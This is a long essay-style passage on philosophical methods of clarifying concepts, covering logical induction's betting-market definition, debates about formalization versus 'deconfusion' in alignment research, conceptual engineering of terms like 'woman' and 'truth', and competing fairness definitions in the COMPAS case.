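The trouble comes from the rule that if A implies B, then A can't be more probable than B. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone who obeys the rule must be at least as sure about the digit as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and the claim must have probability 0.

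Many mathematicians thought Fermat's last theorem, a claim about sums of powers of whole numbers, was probably true long before Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994. The standard rules of probability required them to be certain of it even before the proof.

The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it with a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure what the computer will output because its input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, or because we haven't had time to work out what the program does. Standard probability theory suits the first kind of uncertainty, which we can resolve by looking at the coin. We have to resolve the second kind by thinking, and the theory only describes how to learn from observation.

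An obvious repair is to apply the rule only after someone has proved that A implies B. This permits uncertainty about mathematics but doesn't determine how confident to be before there is a proof. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a certain fixed distance of each other. Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, but had no theory for working out by how much.

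Nobody knew what would count as a good method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, so "Logical Induction" lists seventeen requirements, most of them from earlier writers. For example, a computer should be able to carry out the method. The method should give a probability of about 10 per cent to a distant digit of π being a 7, and it should predict that its later probabilities will be more accurate than its present ones. Carnap would have recognised this as clarifying the explicandum. One of the requirements, that nobody should be certain of a mathematical claim without a proof, goes back to him.

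### Prices, proofs and traders

The definition adapts an old argument about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the rules of probability by arguing that anyone who breaks them would accept a Dutch book. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem we don't know can also sell us a bet certain to lose, so we would have to know all of mathematics to be safe from every Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues ask for protection only from bookmakers with limited time to think.

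"Logical Induction" models a reasoner as someone running a market. Each day the reasoner publishes a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every sentence of a mathematical language, and must buy and sell at those prices. A share is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents means 75 per cent confidence. The prices have to be explicit because what people believe differs from what they could work out. Most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but would have to count before saying the same about a long sum of ones.

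Meanwhile, a *deductive process* outputs a growing list of proved sentences. On day *n*, the list might contain every theorem of ordinary arithmetic whose proof is at most *n* characters long. The reasoner's task is to price sentences sensibly well before their proofs appear.

The *traders* are programs that look at the prices so far and place orders. They must be efficiently computable, which here means the time a trader takes to choose its orders on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader can make money without determining which sentences are true. For example, if "A" and "not not A" have different prices, it can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, and profit whether A is true or false.

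Suppose A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, and a trader spends $5 on ten shares of each.

| Which sentences are true | Value of the shares | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | $20 | $15 |
| A only | $10 | $5 |
| B only | $10 | $5 |
| Neither | $0 | −$5 |

Once the deductive process proves "A or B", the last row is impossible, and the trader is at least $5 ahead even if nobody ever proves or refutes A or B separately. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and gain without limit. To prevent this, the two prices must add up to at least a dollar, as standard probability theory also requires when at least one of two claims has to be true.

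Each day, we value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth and falsehood that the sentences proved so far allow. The trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. A trader may therefore buy shares in a sentence before it is proved. If "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day and the proof appears on day 40, a trader who buys one share a day has never risked more than $20, and its guaranteed profit then grows by 50 cents a day forever. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

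It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because traders respond to the prices and could profit whatever the prices are. Consider the sentence "Today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true, and traders should buy. Otherwise it is false, and they should sell. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, they would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between.

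Their algorithm combines all the traders into one. It scales down each trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than a fixed budget, with separate copies for budgets of 1, 2, 3 dollars and so on. The copy of trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars gets a weight of 1/2^(*k*+*b*). With these weights, the combined "supertrader" can never lose more than $2, and it would exploit the market if any single trader could. Each day the algorithm searches for prices that limit the supertrader's gain to a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true. This daily limit shrinks fast enough to keep the total gain below a fixed bound. The supertrader therefore never exploits the market, so no single trader does either.

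### What the theorems guarantee

Most of the theorems have the same kind of proof: if the prices lacked some good property, a trader could make money from the flaw. For example, the price of every sentence eventually settles down. If it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove the following:

- In the limit, the prices obey the ordinary rules of probability. Every theorem approaches a dollar and every contradiction approaches zero. A sentence that nobody can prove or refute from the axioms settles somewhere strictly in between.
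- The prices outpace the proofs. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers every input. For each input *n*, the claim that the output will be 0, 1 or 2 is easy to write down, and its price on day *n* approaches a dollar as *n* grows, even if running the program takes vastly longer than *n* days. The researchers compare this to G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.
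- If no efficient method can predict certain distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, and stays near there until somebody can compute the digit.
- The reasoner has accurate opinions about its own prices. For versions of the self-referring sentence about later and later days, the price approaches 50 cents, hovering so close that the traders can't tell which side of 50 it is on.

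These results remove the original puzzle. Somebody can be 10 per cent confident about a digit of π and have a computable way of forming such opinions, yet no efficient bookmaker can win unlimited money from them. Good and others knew before the 2016 paper that the standard rules suit only someone who knows every logical consequence of their beliefs. The paper contributed a replacement for those rules.

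### How good an explication is it?

Logical induction does well on fruitfulness, which Carnap judged for logical concepts by how many theorems they help to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the definition to meet only two of their seventeen requirements: that the method be computable and that efficient bookmakers can't exploit it. They then proved that ten others follow. They take this as evidence that they have captured part of what it means to reason well about mathematics. It is fairly good evidence, because other people had proposed most of those ten for their own reasons and the definition doesn't assume them.

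Logical induction also improves on Carnap's rule, which gives every universal law a probability of zero in an infinite world. A logical inductor gives some positive probability to every law that the axioms don't refute.

Similarity is harder to judge. The definition agrees with what people say about digits of π and about patterns of theorems, but it constrains only the infinite sequence of prices. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days, so a market that prices "1 + 1 = 3" at 99 cents for its first billion days can meet the definition. The definition also can't determine an answer to the paper's opening question about Zhang's theorem, since different logical inductors can give any answer on a particular day. They can also disagree forever about sentences that the axioms don't settle.

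Logical induction gives an exact version of the concept of a reasonable way to change one's mind about mathematics over an unlimited time. That concept is worth having, but it differs from what people usually mean when they call a conjecture probable, which is that what is known now supports it. It is also far from Carnap's explicandum, the support that particular evidence gives a particular hypothesis. By contrast, once we choose one of Carnap's rules and a language, we get a number for every hypothesis after any amount of evidence, but these numbers can't represent uncertainty about mathematics because every theorem gets 1.

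De Benedetto points out that Carnap, in his reply to Strawson, treated exactness as relative to a task. By that standard, the definition of logical induction is exact enough for proving theorems about idealised reasoners, but not for advising a mathematician today, because it doesn't rule out any probabilities she might assign now.

The definition is short once the market is defined, but parts of it are arbitrary. Garrabrant and colleagues limit traders to polynomial time because this is mathematically convenient, and say that a stricter limit would give a faster but less capable reasoner. The exact family of trading strategies is also somewhat arbitrary. Carnap would probably not have minded, because he ranked simplicity last among his criteria for an explication.

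The algorithm is useless in practice, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". They also prove that no program can compute how long a theorem's price will take to come close to a dollar. If one could, we could identify any sentence that isn't a theorem because its price would fail to get that close in time. Combined with a search for proofs, this would let a computer decide whether any sentence is provable, which is impossible. Slow convergence is therefore partly inherent in the problem, and a better algorithm can't eliminate it.

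They never intended the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can carry out exactly. Solomonoff's method combines every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones, and practical methods that combine many predictors work on a similar principle. In 2016 they expected logical inductors to replace all-knowing reasoners in theoretical models, including those of game theory and economics, and hoped that more practical methods would follow. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Conitzer, later drew on logical induction for a theory of decisions, in which an agent keeps testing efficiently computable hypotheses about what to do and follows those that deliver the rewards they predict.

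That work addresses something the original leaves out. A logical inductor can't decide which questions are worth thinking about, and it may not help with working out what would follow if a deterministic program chose an action that it provably won't choose. The price it assigns to a false claim falls towards zero, and no theorem ensures that it gives sensible estimates of what would follow from the claim. Soares said in 2018 that logical induction offers at least a clue about why people say "probably" in mathematics, but is "not a full answer" to how such reasoning works.

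### Is formalization the same as deconfusion?

In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, Shimi (2021) wrote that "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization", and called it a mistake to think that deconfusion means turning philosophy into mathematics. Many people had come to think so after Soares praised the formal work of Cantor and Maxwell. Shimi was criticizing a MIRI blog post by Muehlhauser, which described research on safe AI as moving from philosophy to mathematics to engineering and used Judea Pearl's theory of causality as its main example.

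Pearl's theory separates two things that people can mean when they say one event makes another more likely. Suppose the air pressure is low on half of all days, and a barometer always shows it correctly. Storms occur on 80 per cent of low-pressure days and 10 per cent of other days. Someone who *sees* a low reading should give a storm a probability of 80 per cent, but someone who *forces* the needle down should give it only 45 per cent, the average over all days.

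Pearl represents the situation as a diagram, with one arrow from pressure to barometer and another from pressure to storm. We work out the effect of forcing a variable to take some value by deleting the arrows that point to it and then calculating as usual. Once we delete the arrow to the barometer, we can infer nothing about the pressure from the reading.

In the comments on Shimi's essay, Bensinger replied that Pearl had achieved deconfusion about causality, not just formalized it. He agreed that "deconfusion" was the clearer word for the goal. He also denied that MIRI had wanted to formalize all of philosophy. As he remembered it, the researchers had tried to sketch how to align an AI system, immediately run into problems about self-reference and hypothetical choices, and tried to clear these up so they could return to the sketch.

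Shimi answered that even Pearl's theory might not be the right one, because later work by Garrabrant had cast doubt on some of its assumptions. For instance, Pearl's method starts from a list of variables already chosen, which Garrabrant's finite factored sets don't need. Shimi's underlying worry was that a formal model looks so much more serious than the vague intuition behind it that researchers forget they were trying to understand the intuition. Shimi had once believed that nobody could contribute to alignment without very advanced mathematics, and had met newcomers who believed the same.

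The point about Garrabrant is weak. A theory can clear up a confusion and still need replacing later, as zoologists' concept of a fish did. Bensinger is right that distinguishing seeing from forcing improves understanding as well as rigour. But Shimi is right that people can make such gains without mathematics. For example, researchers noticed that AI systems with very different goals would often have reason to seek the same things, such as money and computing power. This idea cleared up much confusion about why a system with a harmless-sounding goal might be dangerous, well before anyone had a satisfactory formal version of it.

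Formal work can show that several sensible ideas conflict, which informal work rarely can. One of the seventeen requirements is that a reasoner's confidence in a universal claim should approach certainty as it sees more and more instances of the claim, until it has seen them all. No computable method can satisfy this requirement and also obey the rules of probability in the limit, so a logical inductor doesn't satisfy it. Someone who only reflected on the word "probably" would be unlikely to discover this conflict.

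Formal work can also correct an intuition, such as the idea that if we learn we will be more than 80 per cent confident of something tomorrow, we should be at least 80 per cent confident of it now. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) show that this principle fails for the sentence "Tomorrow I will be less than 80 per cent confident of this sentence". If we learn that our confidence in it tomorrow will be above 80 per cent, we know the sentence is false and should give it almost no credence now. They prove a weaker principle, in which the reasoner learns its future confidence only to limited precision.

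### Must a formal concept both match and differ?

The philosophers Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck think that formalization always involves a conflict, which they call the paradox of adequate formalization. A formal concept has to be similar enough to the informal one to be about the same thing, but it has to differ from it to be useful, because it is useful only if people can learn something from it that they couldn't learn from the informal concept. They see this as a version of the paradox of analysis, and as a conflict between Carnap's criteria of similarity and fruitfulness. Carnap accepted that the two concepts would differ, but even he could not give up similarity altogether.

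They defend the mismatch by pointing to simple statistical formulas that predict better than experts. In one typical study from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review, trained counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing each student for 45 minutes. A formula that used only school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that formal rules help because people can apply them mechanically, without slipping back into misleading habits of thought. This explains why a difference from ordinary thinking can be an advantage. But the formula's predictions could be checked against the grades the students eventually received, and nobody can check in the same way whether a definition of good reasoning is correct.

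The paradox is also less severe than it sounds, because an explication can match the old concept in some cases and differ from it in others. Logical induction agrees with the opinion people already had about distant digits of π, and it gives an answer about how confident to be in a sentence about its own price, where hardly anyone had an opinion. The principle about tomorrow's confidence is a harder case because it requires rejecting an intuition, but people can follow the argument for it without accepting the theory.

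Almost everybody would say that the market that overprices "1 + 1 = 3" for a billion days reasons badly during that time. It still meets the definition of a logical inductor, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no argument that ordinary opinion is wrong about this. They don't claim to need one, because they offer logical induction only as a partial solution.

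## How much of deconfusion does conceptual engineering already cover?

Carnap's explication is one of several methods that philosophers now call conceptual engineering. Conceptual engineers assess concepts, and design, revise or replace them to serve a purpose better. Carnap mostly wanted concepts for science, but the purpose can also be political or legal. Shimi described conceptual engineering as creating concepts for a purpose instead of looking for their essence, and admitted that this is close to making a handle. Alignment researchers may therefore have given a new name to something philosophers were already doing.

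### Revising "woman" and replacing "true"

The standard example is Haslanger's work on gender. In a 2000 paper, she asked what the concept of a woman should be, given the aim of understanding and resisting oppression, rather than what people ordinarily mean by "woman". Her answer, roughly, was that someone is a woman if society subordinates them because people take their body to show a female role in reproduction. She later called this kind of inquiry ameliorative analysis.

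Haslanger's definition fails as an analysis of the ordinary word "woman", since a queen whom nobody subordinates is still a woman. Haslanger could accept this mismatch because she wanted to pick out a social position, which she hoped nobody would occupy in future. Katharine Jenkins raised a more serious objection in 2016, arguing that the definition leaves out trans women whom other people do not perceive as female, and that a movement for gender justice ought to include them. Haslanger can't dismiss this objection as she can the queen example, because it appeals to the purpose of the concept.

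Kevin Scharp's purpose in *Replacing Truth* (2013) was to avoid contradiction. People take two rules about truth for granted. If snow is white, we can infer that the sentence "Snow is white" is true, and if the sentence is true, we can infer that snow is white. Now consider "This sentence is not true". If it is true, the second rule implies that it is not true. If it is not true, then things are as it says, and the first rule implies that it is true. Scharp concludes that the concept of truth is inconsistent, and replaces it with *ascending truth*, which obeys the first rule, and *descending truth*, which obeys the second.

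The paradox then disappears. Take "This sentence is not descending true". If it were descending true, the second rule would imply that it was not, so it is not descending true. That is what the sentence says, so with ordinary truth we would infer that it is true after all. But descending truth does not obey the first rule, so we cannot make that inference, and no contradiction follows. The drawback is that we have proved a sentence and must deny that it is descending true.

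For ordinary sentences like "Snow is white", the two concepts agree. Scharp would let people keep the word "true" in daily life and use the replacements where paradoxes cause trouble, as in theories of meaning. He compares this to physics, where relativity replaced Newton's concept of mass with two concepts that nearly coincide at everyday speeds.

Scharp's project resembles Soares's example of infinity, because in both cases a proof shows that the old way of talking leads to contradictions. Haslanger's project is different, because people could talk about women without any confusion and still have a concept that is little help against injustice. Conceptual engineering therefore deals with faults that deconfusion was never meant to correct.

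Chalmers defines conceptual engineering as designing, implementing and evaluating concepts. He distinguishes *de novo* engineering, which builds a new concept, from re-engineering, which fixes or replaces an old one. Haslanger re-engineered "woman". The philosophers who introduced "supervenience" (A supervenes on B if things can't differ in A without also differing in B) built a new concept. Scharp's case is less clear, because he built two new concepts to do an old one's job. Chalmers's example of a hard case is a new bridge over the Hudson River, built beside an old one to replace it. He also asks whether the engineer keeps the old word, as Haslanger did, or introduces a new one, as Scharp did.

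### Can anyone change what a word means?

Keeping the old word creates a problem, because other people are already using it. Cappelen thinks that a word's meaning depends partly on facts outside its speakers' heads, including what experts believe and how people have used the word since its introduction. He considers these facts too messy to understand fully and outside our control, according to *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering* (Koch, Löhr and Pinder 2023). On this view, a philosopher who proposes a better meaning for "war" is very unlikely to change what the word means.

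Deutsch (2020), in *Speaker's reference, stipulation, and a dilemma for conceptual engineers*, turned this doubt into a dilemma. He distinguishes what a word means in a language from what a speaker uses it to convey. If he announces that he will use "dog" to mean cats for the next minute and then says "Dogs purr", his listeners will understand that he is talking about cats, but the English word "dog" will still mean dogs. Even if he published a paper declaring that "dog" shall permanently mean cats, and gained loyal followers, he and his followers would change only what they themselves meant by the word.

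Deutsch accepts that words change their meanings. "Meat", for instance, once meant food in general. But he says nobody knows how many people have to use a word in a new way, or for how long, before its meaning changes. So in his view, conceptual engineers who want to change the language don't know how to do it, and those who only want to change what they themselves mean are doing something trivial. They can also introduce new technical terms, but philosophers have always done that.

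Koch replies in *There is no dilemma for conceptual engineering* that there are groups between one speaker and a whole language. It is possible to persuade the researchers in a field to use a term in the same improved way, and doing so is not trivial, because they need to understand one another.

Koch also defends the more ambitious project. "Madagascar" used to refer to part of the African mainland, until Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island. Gareth Evans and Michael Devitt explained such changes by proposing, roughly, that a word refers to whatever causes most of the beliefs people express with it. As people used "Madagascar" for the island, the island eventually came to cause most of the beliefs they expressed with the word, so the word came to refer to it. Koch infers that a group can change a word's meaning by using it consistently in the new way and persuading others to join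 in. Deutsch objects that nobody can tell in advance whether this will work. Koch concedes that there is no guarantee, but replies that people also pursue lower carbon emissions and less poverty, over which they have only collective, long-term control.

Deutsch (2021), in *Still the same dilemma for conceptual engineers*, was not persuaded. Koch seems right about groups of researchers, but his Marco Polo example doesn't support the larger claim very well. Marco Polo made a mistake, and nobody planned the result. The example shows that a change in use can change a meaning, which Deutsch had never denied, but not that anyone can steer the change.

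It may not matter much whether they can. Jennifer Nado imagines a God of Semantics who reveals that the word "marriage" will always refer only to unions of a man and a woman, however people use it. She thinks campaigners would keep trying to persuade people to classify same-sex couples with other married couples, and would be right to feel they had succeeded if people did so, because they wanted to change how people classify couples.

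Deutsch's dilemma is even less of a threat to deconfusion. Alignment researchers often introduce new terms, such as "logical inductor", for a small group of colleagues. Deutsch would call this trivial, but he means only that attaching a new word to a phenomenon is easy. According to Koch, Deutsch agrees that the hard part is finding a phenomenon worth naming, which is close to Shimi's warning that anyone can write down a formal definition. The word "alignment" is a better case for Cappelen, because the researchers who first spoke of "AI alignment" could not stop others from using the phrase for different aims.

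### Suspended Reason's attack on Chalmers

LessWrong readers could learn about conceptual engineering a year before Shimi decided against using the name. *Conceptual Engineering*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous Suspended Reason, presents the field as the cure for philosophers' habit of seeking necessary and sufficient conditions and refuting them with counterexamples. The essay calls this change a paradigm shift after 2,500 years of bad practice, which is an exaggeration because Carnap had described explication 70 years earlier.

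Much of the essay attacks Chalmers. In a lecture on conceptual engineering, Chalmers looked up what engineering associations mean by "engineering", reduced their answers to designing, building and analysing, and then changed two words to suit concepts. Suspended Reason admits that the resulting definition isn't bad but complains that Chalmers was doing conceptual analysis again, whereas an engineer would have started from the problem the new method was supposed to solve.

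The name "conceptual engineering" was also partly an accident, which is a good argument against deriving the method from it. Simon Blackburn used the term in 1999 for reflecting on ideas, such as knowledge and objectivity, that people normally use without examining. If philosophers had settled on a rival name such as "conceptual ethics", Chalmers would have looked up a different word and reached a different account, even though the problem would have been the same.

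Suspended Reason is less convincing about the bridge. The essay says only a philosophers' trade union would need to know whether a replacement is "technically new", and that what matters is what it does differently, such as carrying a bicycle lane. But people who repair an old concept, unlike people who build a new one, have to deal with everyone who already uses it. Deutsch's dilemma depends on this difference.

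The essay bases its own proposal on the idea that a concept bundles features that usually occur together. Suppose clay soil is always dark and sandy soil is always light, and gardeners and artists who work with earth use the same two words for them. Gardeners care how well the soil holds water, while the artists care about its colour. If someone finds light-coloured clay, the two groups will classify it in opposite ways. Suspended Reason recommends splitting such a concept in two, and warns against letting one group declare that its half is the true meaning. Chalmers gives the same advice for verbal disputes, where he replaces "freedom" with freedom₁ and freedom₂, so the two writers differ less than the essay suggests.

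### What machine learning needs from its concepts

If we choose between definitions by purpose, we need to know which purposes a concept serves. In *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning* (2026), Grote and Huang list five purposes that concepts serve in machine learning, along with ways concepts fail to serve them.

| Purpose | A concept that serves it | A concept that fails |
|---|---|---|
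| Unifying research | "Loss function", for whatever quantity engineers train a system to minimise | "Robustness", which subfields define differently, so that researchers seem to contradict one another |
| Explaining results | "Performative prediction", for a prediction that changes what it predicts | "Regularization", which once covered only deliberate steps to stop a system from memorising its data, and so couldn't explain why some systems generalise well without them |
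| Inspiring new methods | "Attention", which engineers borrowed from psychology | "Empathy" and similar words, when they lead people to overestimate a language model |
| Guiding choices | "Epistemic risk", for the harm that a system's errors may do | "Interpretability", which has too many meanings to tell engineers which systems to use |
| Regulating AI | "Differential privacy", for an exact limit on what data can reveal about one person | "Discrimination", which laws leave general and programs need to measure exactly |

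Some of these failures are kinds of confusion on Shimi's list. Researchers who argue about whether a model is "robust" may have no crux, and people who talk about "interpretability" have too many threads. Maya Krishnan suggests dropping the word "interpretability" and saying which information about a system people need and why, much as Yudkowsky advises. "Discrimination" is a different problem, because a lawyer and a programmer may each be clear about what they mean by it and still be unable to use the same concept.

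Grote and Huang also think it is easier to get a revised concept adopted in machine learning than in everyday language, because a few influential papers or a change to the textbooks can be enough. To be adopted, the new concept has to stay fairly close to the old one, and people must be able to turn it into something they can compute or measure. François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills spread widely because he published a test with it, and the test became a million-dollar competition.

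Differential privacy spread partly because it comes with a guarantee. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε is a number the publisher chooses. If ε is 0.1, no result is more than about 10.5 per cent more likely with your data than without it. Officials can negotiate over the value of ε without understanding the proofs.

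Other good ideas are hard to measure. Many people think a fair program should treat combinations of groups fairly, such as black women, and not only black people and women as separate groups. But ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 5,000 people has fewer than five people per combination on average, too few for any useful test. Researchers can relax the test for small groups, but this lowers the standard for people whom society often already treats badly.

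Grote and Huang conclude that a concept nobody can formalise is unlikely to influence practice. Much deconfusion starts with such concepts. Grote and Huang allow that these concepts can still show where the limits of mathematics lie, and an informal idea can lead to a formal one, as the psychological idea of attention did. An exact definition is also not enough to make a concept influence practice. Logical induction has one, but machine learning researchers have had no use for it.

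### Repairing the concept of fairness

Fairness is their example of a concept that needs repair because it is inconsistent. US courts have used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica journalists studied its record in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had given high risk scores to a larger share of black people than white people. Its defenders replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups.

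They were using two definitions of fairness. *Equalized odds* requires a program to make each kind of error at the same rate in both groups. *Predictive parity* requires that the people the program flags as high-risk go on to reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Both sound reasonable, but they conflict whenever one group reoffends more often than the other, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly.

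Suppose 60 per cent of people with long criminal records reoffend, compared with 20 per cent of people with short ones. A program flags everyone with a long record and nobody else. In group A, 60 out of 100 people have long records, and in group B, 20 out of 100 do. The last column of the table describes a smaller comparison between people with similar records.

| | Group A | Group B | Each group after matching |
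|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffend | 36 | 12 | 12 |
| Flagged, and do not reoffend | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| Not flagged, but reoffend | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Not flagged, and do not reoffend | 32 | 64 | 32 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 43% | 11% | 20% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 18% | 57% | 40% |

The program satisfies predictive parity, since 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend in either group. But it flags 43 per cent of the harmless people in group A and only 11 per cent in group B, so it violates equalized odds. *Capuchin* (2019) gives an equation, due to Alexandra Chouldechova, that explains the conflict. In each group, the share of non-reoffenders flagged, divided by the share of reoffenders flagged, equals

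(reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders) × (flagged non-reoffenders ÷ flagged reoffenders).

For group A this is 44/56 × 24/36, or about 0.52, and for group B 28/72 × 8/12, or about 0.26. Predictive parity makes the second fraction the same in both groups. If the first fraction differs, the results differ too, so the two groups can't have the same error rates.

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, resolved the conflict by changing both definitions. According to Grote and Huang, he clarified why people want each one, modified them while keeping their appeal, and then proved that a program can satisfy both new versions. The modification uses matching, a statistical method that compares only people who are alike in certain respects.

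In the example, we can pair people from the two groups who have similar records. This gives 20 pairs with long records and 40 with short ones, and leaves out 40 people from each group. The matched groups reoffend at the same rate, so the equation no longer forces their error rates to differ, and the program passes both tests. It could still fail both if it treated the groups differently. For example, if it also flagged a random half of the group A people with short records, it would flag 60 per cent of the harmless matched people in group A, and only 40 per cent of the matched people it flagged in that group would reoffend.

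Beigang's repair is a good example of what Shimi wanted from deconfusion. People had been using one word to say incompatible things, the confusion affected decisions about prisoners, and Beigang argues that his new definitions preserve what people cared about. In his thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), Beigang also separates the fairness of predictions from the fairness of the decisions that people base on them, which he thinks earlier writers had confused.

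The repair has limits. If the police arrest people in group A more often for the same behaviour, those people will have longer records, and matching on records will hide the injustice. Someone has to make a moral decision about which similarities count. A critic who objected that the program flags harmless people in group A nearly four times as often might also say Beigang has changed the subject.

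Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, tried matching on 8,732 of the Broward County records, pairing defendants by sex, age, earlier convictions and charge. COMPAS flagged harmless black defendants more often than harmless white ones by 22 percentage points before matching and by 8 points after. The gap in the reliability of a high score fell from 5 points to just under 3. Matching therefore reduced the conflict between the two tests but did not remove it.

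It also changed who was in the sample. People with no earlier convictions went from 29 per cent of the records to 51 per cent, and some records appeared as many as seven times. Better data could reduce these problems, but defendants differ in too many ways for anyone to match them perfectly.

### Scientific and moral purposes

*Two Kinds of Conceptual Engineering* (Veit and Browning, 2026) distinguishes naturalist conceptual engineering, which improves concepts for science, from moral conceptual engineering, which improves them for moral, social or political ends. Both use the same method and differ only in their standards for success. "Fairness" has to meet both sets of standards, because it has to satisfy statisticians as well as people who care about justice.

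The concept of disease shows how the standards can conflict. Some philosophers of medicine define disease as biological dysfunction, while others think the term always involves a value judgment. Veit and Browning suggest that the two sides may want the concept for different purposes. A definition based only on reproductive fitness might suit some biologists, but people could use it to call homosexuality a disease, which Veit and Browning think is a good reason not to classify diseases that way. One solution is to have two concepts, as in Christopher Boorse's 1975 proposal to separate "disease", a biological notion, from "illness", which involves values.

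Splitting the concept works less well for animal welfare. Scientists disagree about whether farmers should keep pigs in narrow stalls, partly because they mean different things by "welfare" and so measure different things. Legislators rely on the scientists' findings, so Veit and Browning want both groups to use the same concept in many cases. That concept has to refer to something that scientists can measure and that matters morally.

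Their distinction helps people notice that they want different things from a word, but it offers no guidance for when one concept can't provide both. Deconfusion has the same difficulty. Shimi allows deconfusion to serve any application, and two researchers may want to study "alignment" for different reasons. One may need a quantity to measure in today's systems, while the other may want to know whether a future system would be safe. A definition that works for the first researcher could falsely reassure the second.

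### Shimi's reasons for rejecting the name

Shimi gave four reasons for not calling deconfusion conceptual engineering. The only one mainly about method is that conceptual engineering does not include building languages or translating between them. Whether it includes building languages depends on whose definition we use. Veit and Browning include whole systems of classification, and side with Otto Neurath, who compared people to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, one beam at a time, until they may have replaced all of it. Shimi's claim better fits what conceptual engineers usually do, since most of their examples concern a single word, such as "woman" or "war".

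Translation is a clearer difference. Using coordinates to turn a question about curves into one about equations doesn't revise either concept. Conceptual engineers do borrow concepts, but borrowing "attention" from psychology did not make any psychological finding true of computers. But this kind of translation is common in mathematics and physics, so it doesn't make deconfusion unusual among the sciences.

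The second reason is that "engineering" has the wrong connotations. Shimi's example is that a story about how an AI system goes wrong can be a handle, though few people would call storytelling engineering. The methods differ slightly here, because conceptual engineers usually want a revised definition and would treat a story as a step towards one. But the objection to the word is a matter of taste. Suspended Reason uses "engineering" to mean starting from a problem and designing something to solve it, which is very close to Shimi's requirement that deconfusion have an application.

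Shimi also pointed out that some alignment researchers were already using "deconfusion" in a similar sense. This is a sensible reason to keep the word, but it concerns only the name. The researchers also did not all understand the word in the same way. Shimi complained that people used it only for fundamental theory or for clear explanations of existing results, and tried to persuade them to use it more broadly. By Koch's standard, this was an attempt to re-engineer the concept of deconfusion.

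The last reason is that using conceptual engineering means dealing with a large literature and its disputes, whereas the only thing anyone cited about deconfusion was Soares's original post. Some of that literature is irrelevant to alignment researchers, who don't need a theory of how "Madagascar" came to refer to an island. But they do need to know whose purposes a new definition serves and whether it still answers the question people were asking. These problems arise whatever the method is called, and avoiding the name "conceptual engineering" makes it easier to miss what philosophers have already said about them. For example, Haslanger had been choosing definitions by their purpose for two decades when Shimi proposed doing so.

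Shimi's list leaves out another difference of method. Yudkowsky requires an explanation of why people felt there was a question at all, which isn't part of Carnap's account of explication or the definitions by Chalmers and by Veit and Browning. Scharp's theory partly meets this requirement, because it uses the two rules that people take for granted to explain how they get stuck on "This sentence is not true". Beigang's matching works without an explanation of why anyone found both definitions of fairness convincing.

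## What does each method make of the concept of an agent?

Philosophers and alignment researchers both need the concept of an agent. Philosophers use it in theories of action and responsibility, and alignment researchers worry most about AI systems that competently pursue goals of their own. We can compare the methods by asking each of them about the same four cases:

- A thermostat turns on a boiler when the room falls below 20 degrees.
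- A chess program searches through possible moves and plays the one that leads to the best positions it can find.
- A language-model assistant answers users and also acts for them, for example by editing their files. Training set its internal numbers, which stay fixed while people use it.
- A company sells umbrellas and sets its prices to make a profit.

### What do philosophers count as an agent?

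An agent is, very roughly, a being that can act, so most philosophers have analysed action first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard theory that grew out of Donald Davidson's work. In this theory, people act intentionally when their beliefs, desires and intentions cause what they do in the right way and make it reasonable from their own point of view. Suppose you turn on a light because you want to read, and this alerts a burglar. You didn't alert the burglar intentionally, but it was still something you did, because you did it by intentionally turning on the light.

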